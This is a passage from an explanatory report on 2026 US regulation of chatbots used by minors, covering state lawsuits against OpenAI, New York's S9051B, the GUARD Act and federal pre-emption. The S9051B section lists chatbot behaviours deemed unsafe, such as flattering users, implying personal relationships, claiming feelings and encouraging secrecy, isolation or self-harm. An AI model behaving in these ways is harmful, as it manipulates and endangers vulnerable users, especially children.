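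The largest state action against a chatbot company relies on general consumer protection laws rather than any of these rules. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under those laws, accusing it of harming children and deceiving adults, according to Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists the states as Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, and adds that Florida had sued in June. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders.

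Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have companion chatbot laws that don't take effect until 2027. Consumer protection law let the three states act sooner, and a similar approach had already won $942 million from Meta elsewhere. It also lets a state challenge a company's whole account of its product's safety, but operators can't easily tell in advance what consumer protection law requires of them. A rule requiring a notice every three hours is narrow, but everyone can check whether the notice appeared.

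### New York's alternative: change the behaviour

S9051B doesn't limit how long a teenager can use a chatbot. It limits how the chatbot can behave, and New York's earlier reminder law stays in force alongside it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 28 October 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features, among them a chatbot that:

- suggests that it is human, alive or able to feel emotions
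- implies a personal relationship with the user
- presents opinions as its own, makes emotional appeals or flatters the user
- asks about the user's feelings without being prompted
- uses personal or health information from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours ago
- encourages secrecy, isolation, self-harm or disordered eating

An operator can offer these features only to users whose age it has checked and whom it doesn't know to be minors. The law covers any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive replies in ordinary language, including general assistants. A customer service bot or research tool is exempt only if it can't respond on other subjects.

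New York's approach avoids one of the worst faults of a time limit. It lets a 17-year-old spend four hours on an essay with a plain assistant but doesn't let a 13-year-old spend ten minutes with a simulated girlfriend. It also has better experimental support than California's session limit. The steering experiment found that relationship-seeking versions of an AI increased attachment, which matches what New York regulates much more closely than any study of hours matches California's limit. But the experiment didn't test New York's list of features on teenagers, and it can't show which of those features matter.

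Regulators can also test behaviour from outside. An investigator can open an account as a 14-year-old, ask the chatbot to be her boyfriend and save the reply. The tests of Chinese companion apps used a similar method, and showed why one direct request isn't enough.

It is difficult to decide what counts as prohibited behavior. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Telling a student which of two poems is better could count as a personal opinion, and "Great question" could count as flattery. A court would probably not fine a company for either, but with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, few companies will want to take the risk.

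The memory rule could make a chatbot less safe. OpenAI's safety summaries carry warning signs from one conversation into the next. For a minor in New York, that would mean using health information from an earlier session, which S9051B prohibits with no exception for safety. Adam's Law lets chatbots retain information needed to keep a child safe. New York's attorney general can write rules under S9051B and should use them to allow this too.

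The law will affect adults too. If the operator hasn't checked his age, a widower who has talked to the same companion for two years may have to pass an age check by 1 January or find that it no longer remembers his wife's name. Replika's users felt rejected after a similar change in 2023, so operators should explain beforehand how to get the companion back.

In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State opposed an earlier version of the bill, arguing that it would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools and that requiring age checks contradicted the bill's "actual knowledge" test. The second objection is weaker than it sounds, because the two rules can work together if an operator has to check everyone's age but isn't at fault when a 16-year-old fools a proper check.

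Governor Newsom vetoed California's AB 1064 because companies might exclude minors to avoid breaking its rule about what a chatbot could do. Connecticut has nevertheless adopted a similar rule, which forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions. California requires only "reasonable measures" against much of the behaviour on New York's list, so a company can keep offering a chatbot to teenagers even if it sometimes behaves in those ways. New York's rule leaves companies less room for error, so some may prefer to exclude teenagers.

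### The GUARD Act

The GUARD Act would remove that choice for companions. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the bill, and the Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to his office's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The full Senate had not voted on it by late June, and no vote seems to have followed.

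The committee changed the bill considerably, according to the text on govinfo, the federal government's document service. The original would have required every chatbot to disclose that it wasn't human at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes, six times as often as New York's notice. The amended version keeps only the disclosure at the start, but chatbots would still have to repeat the disclaimer about professional services, such as therapy, at "reasonably regular intervals".

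The committee also narrowed the age checks from all chatbots to AI companions and raised the maximum civil penalty from $100,000 to $250,000 per violation. Under the amended definition, a companion simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction. It must also respond to the user's emotional disclosures, show affection, or present itself as a character or social being. A general assistant that comforts a teenager after a breakup might qualify. With penalties that large, a cautious company could check every user's age or make its assistant respond less warmly.

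On the day the Act took effect, operators would have to freeze every existing companion account until its owner proved they were an adult. Teenagers would lose their companions at once. The 180 days between enactment and that date are enough time to prepare teenagers for the loss, but the bill doesn't require operators to warn users, let them export old chats or provide help from a person.

### The case against bans and age checks

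The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposes the bill in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026). ITIF calls the bill a ban that tramples free speech and cuts parents out of the decision, and argues that companions can help minors as tutors, coaches or therapists. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors* reports that civil liberties and privacy groups consider the bill's language too broad.

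Some evidence suggests that companion chatbots have benefits a ban would remove. The Future of Privacy Forum mentions a Stanford study in which 3% of young adults who used a companion chatbot credited it with temporarily halting suicidal thoughts. This finding is self-reported, has no comparison group, and concerns adults. Even so, a ban that prevented some crises could also remove a source of help in others.

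Ambrose, who works at ITIF, opposes bans, warning labels, legal time limits and mandatory age checks for all users. She proposes a "child flag" that parents could switch on once for each device. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content if it is on. Adults would not have to prove their age, and companies would collect no extra personal data. She also wants better parental controls, including time limits that families choose, and more funding for research.

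The flag resembles California's device signal, except that parents would have to opt in. It would therefore do nothing for a child whose parents hadn't heard of it, or who bought a second-hand phone. California, by contrast, is too strict with some families, since a teenager without a linked parent can't loosen the limits even when they are unreasonable.

Child-safety groups would rather not depend on parents. Common Sense Media promoted New York's law as a way to hold companies responsible for the features they offer, and its *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) credits state attorney general Letitia James as a partner in writing the law. Jim Steyer, the group's founder, answers the privacy objection by calling for strong, "privacy-protective" age assurance. In the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*, he adds that research clearly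 shows nobody under 18 should use unsafe companion chatbots.

The research isn't that clear. The trials of companions so far involved adults and found no large effect on loneliness. But Steyer's group can make a good argument without it. Parents can't supervise every conversation, and a company shouldn't need a parent's instruction to stop its chatbot from telling a child to keep secrets. This argument justifies the rules on secrecy and self-harm more easily than a ban on every simulated friend. An operator could also apply those rules to adults with little downside, which would make a mistake about someone's age less dangerous.

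### Will Congress override the states?

States have moved much faster than Congress. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. Companies complain that they can't follow dozens of different rules, and several federal proposals would replace or suspend state laws (pre-emption).

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Days later, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was offering to support federal online safety laws and age verification if Congress blocked state AI laws.

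The House and Senate disagree about what federal protection should include. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* that the House passed a package of children's online safety bills by 267 votes to 117 in June, but dropped a duty of care that senators consider essential. This duty would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. A Senate committee then advanced four proposals, including protections against chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

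In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). None of these pre-emption proposals seems to have become law.

The wording of any federal law will decide what happens to Adam's Law and S9051B. A broad pre-emption clause could override both before anyone learned whether they worked, and it might take years of lawsuits to settle what a duty of care requires. The GUARD Act, by contrast, would preserve state laws that are at least as protective. If it passed on its own, operators could comply with both it and Adam's Law by keeping minors off companion chatbots. California's two-hour limit would then matter mainly for general assistants that fall outside the federal definition,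 and would often restrict teenagers who were using them for homework.
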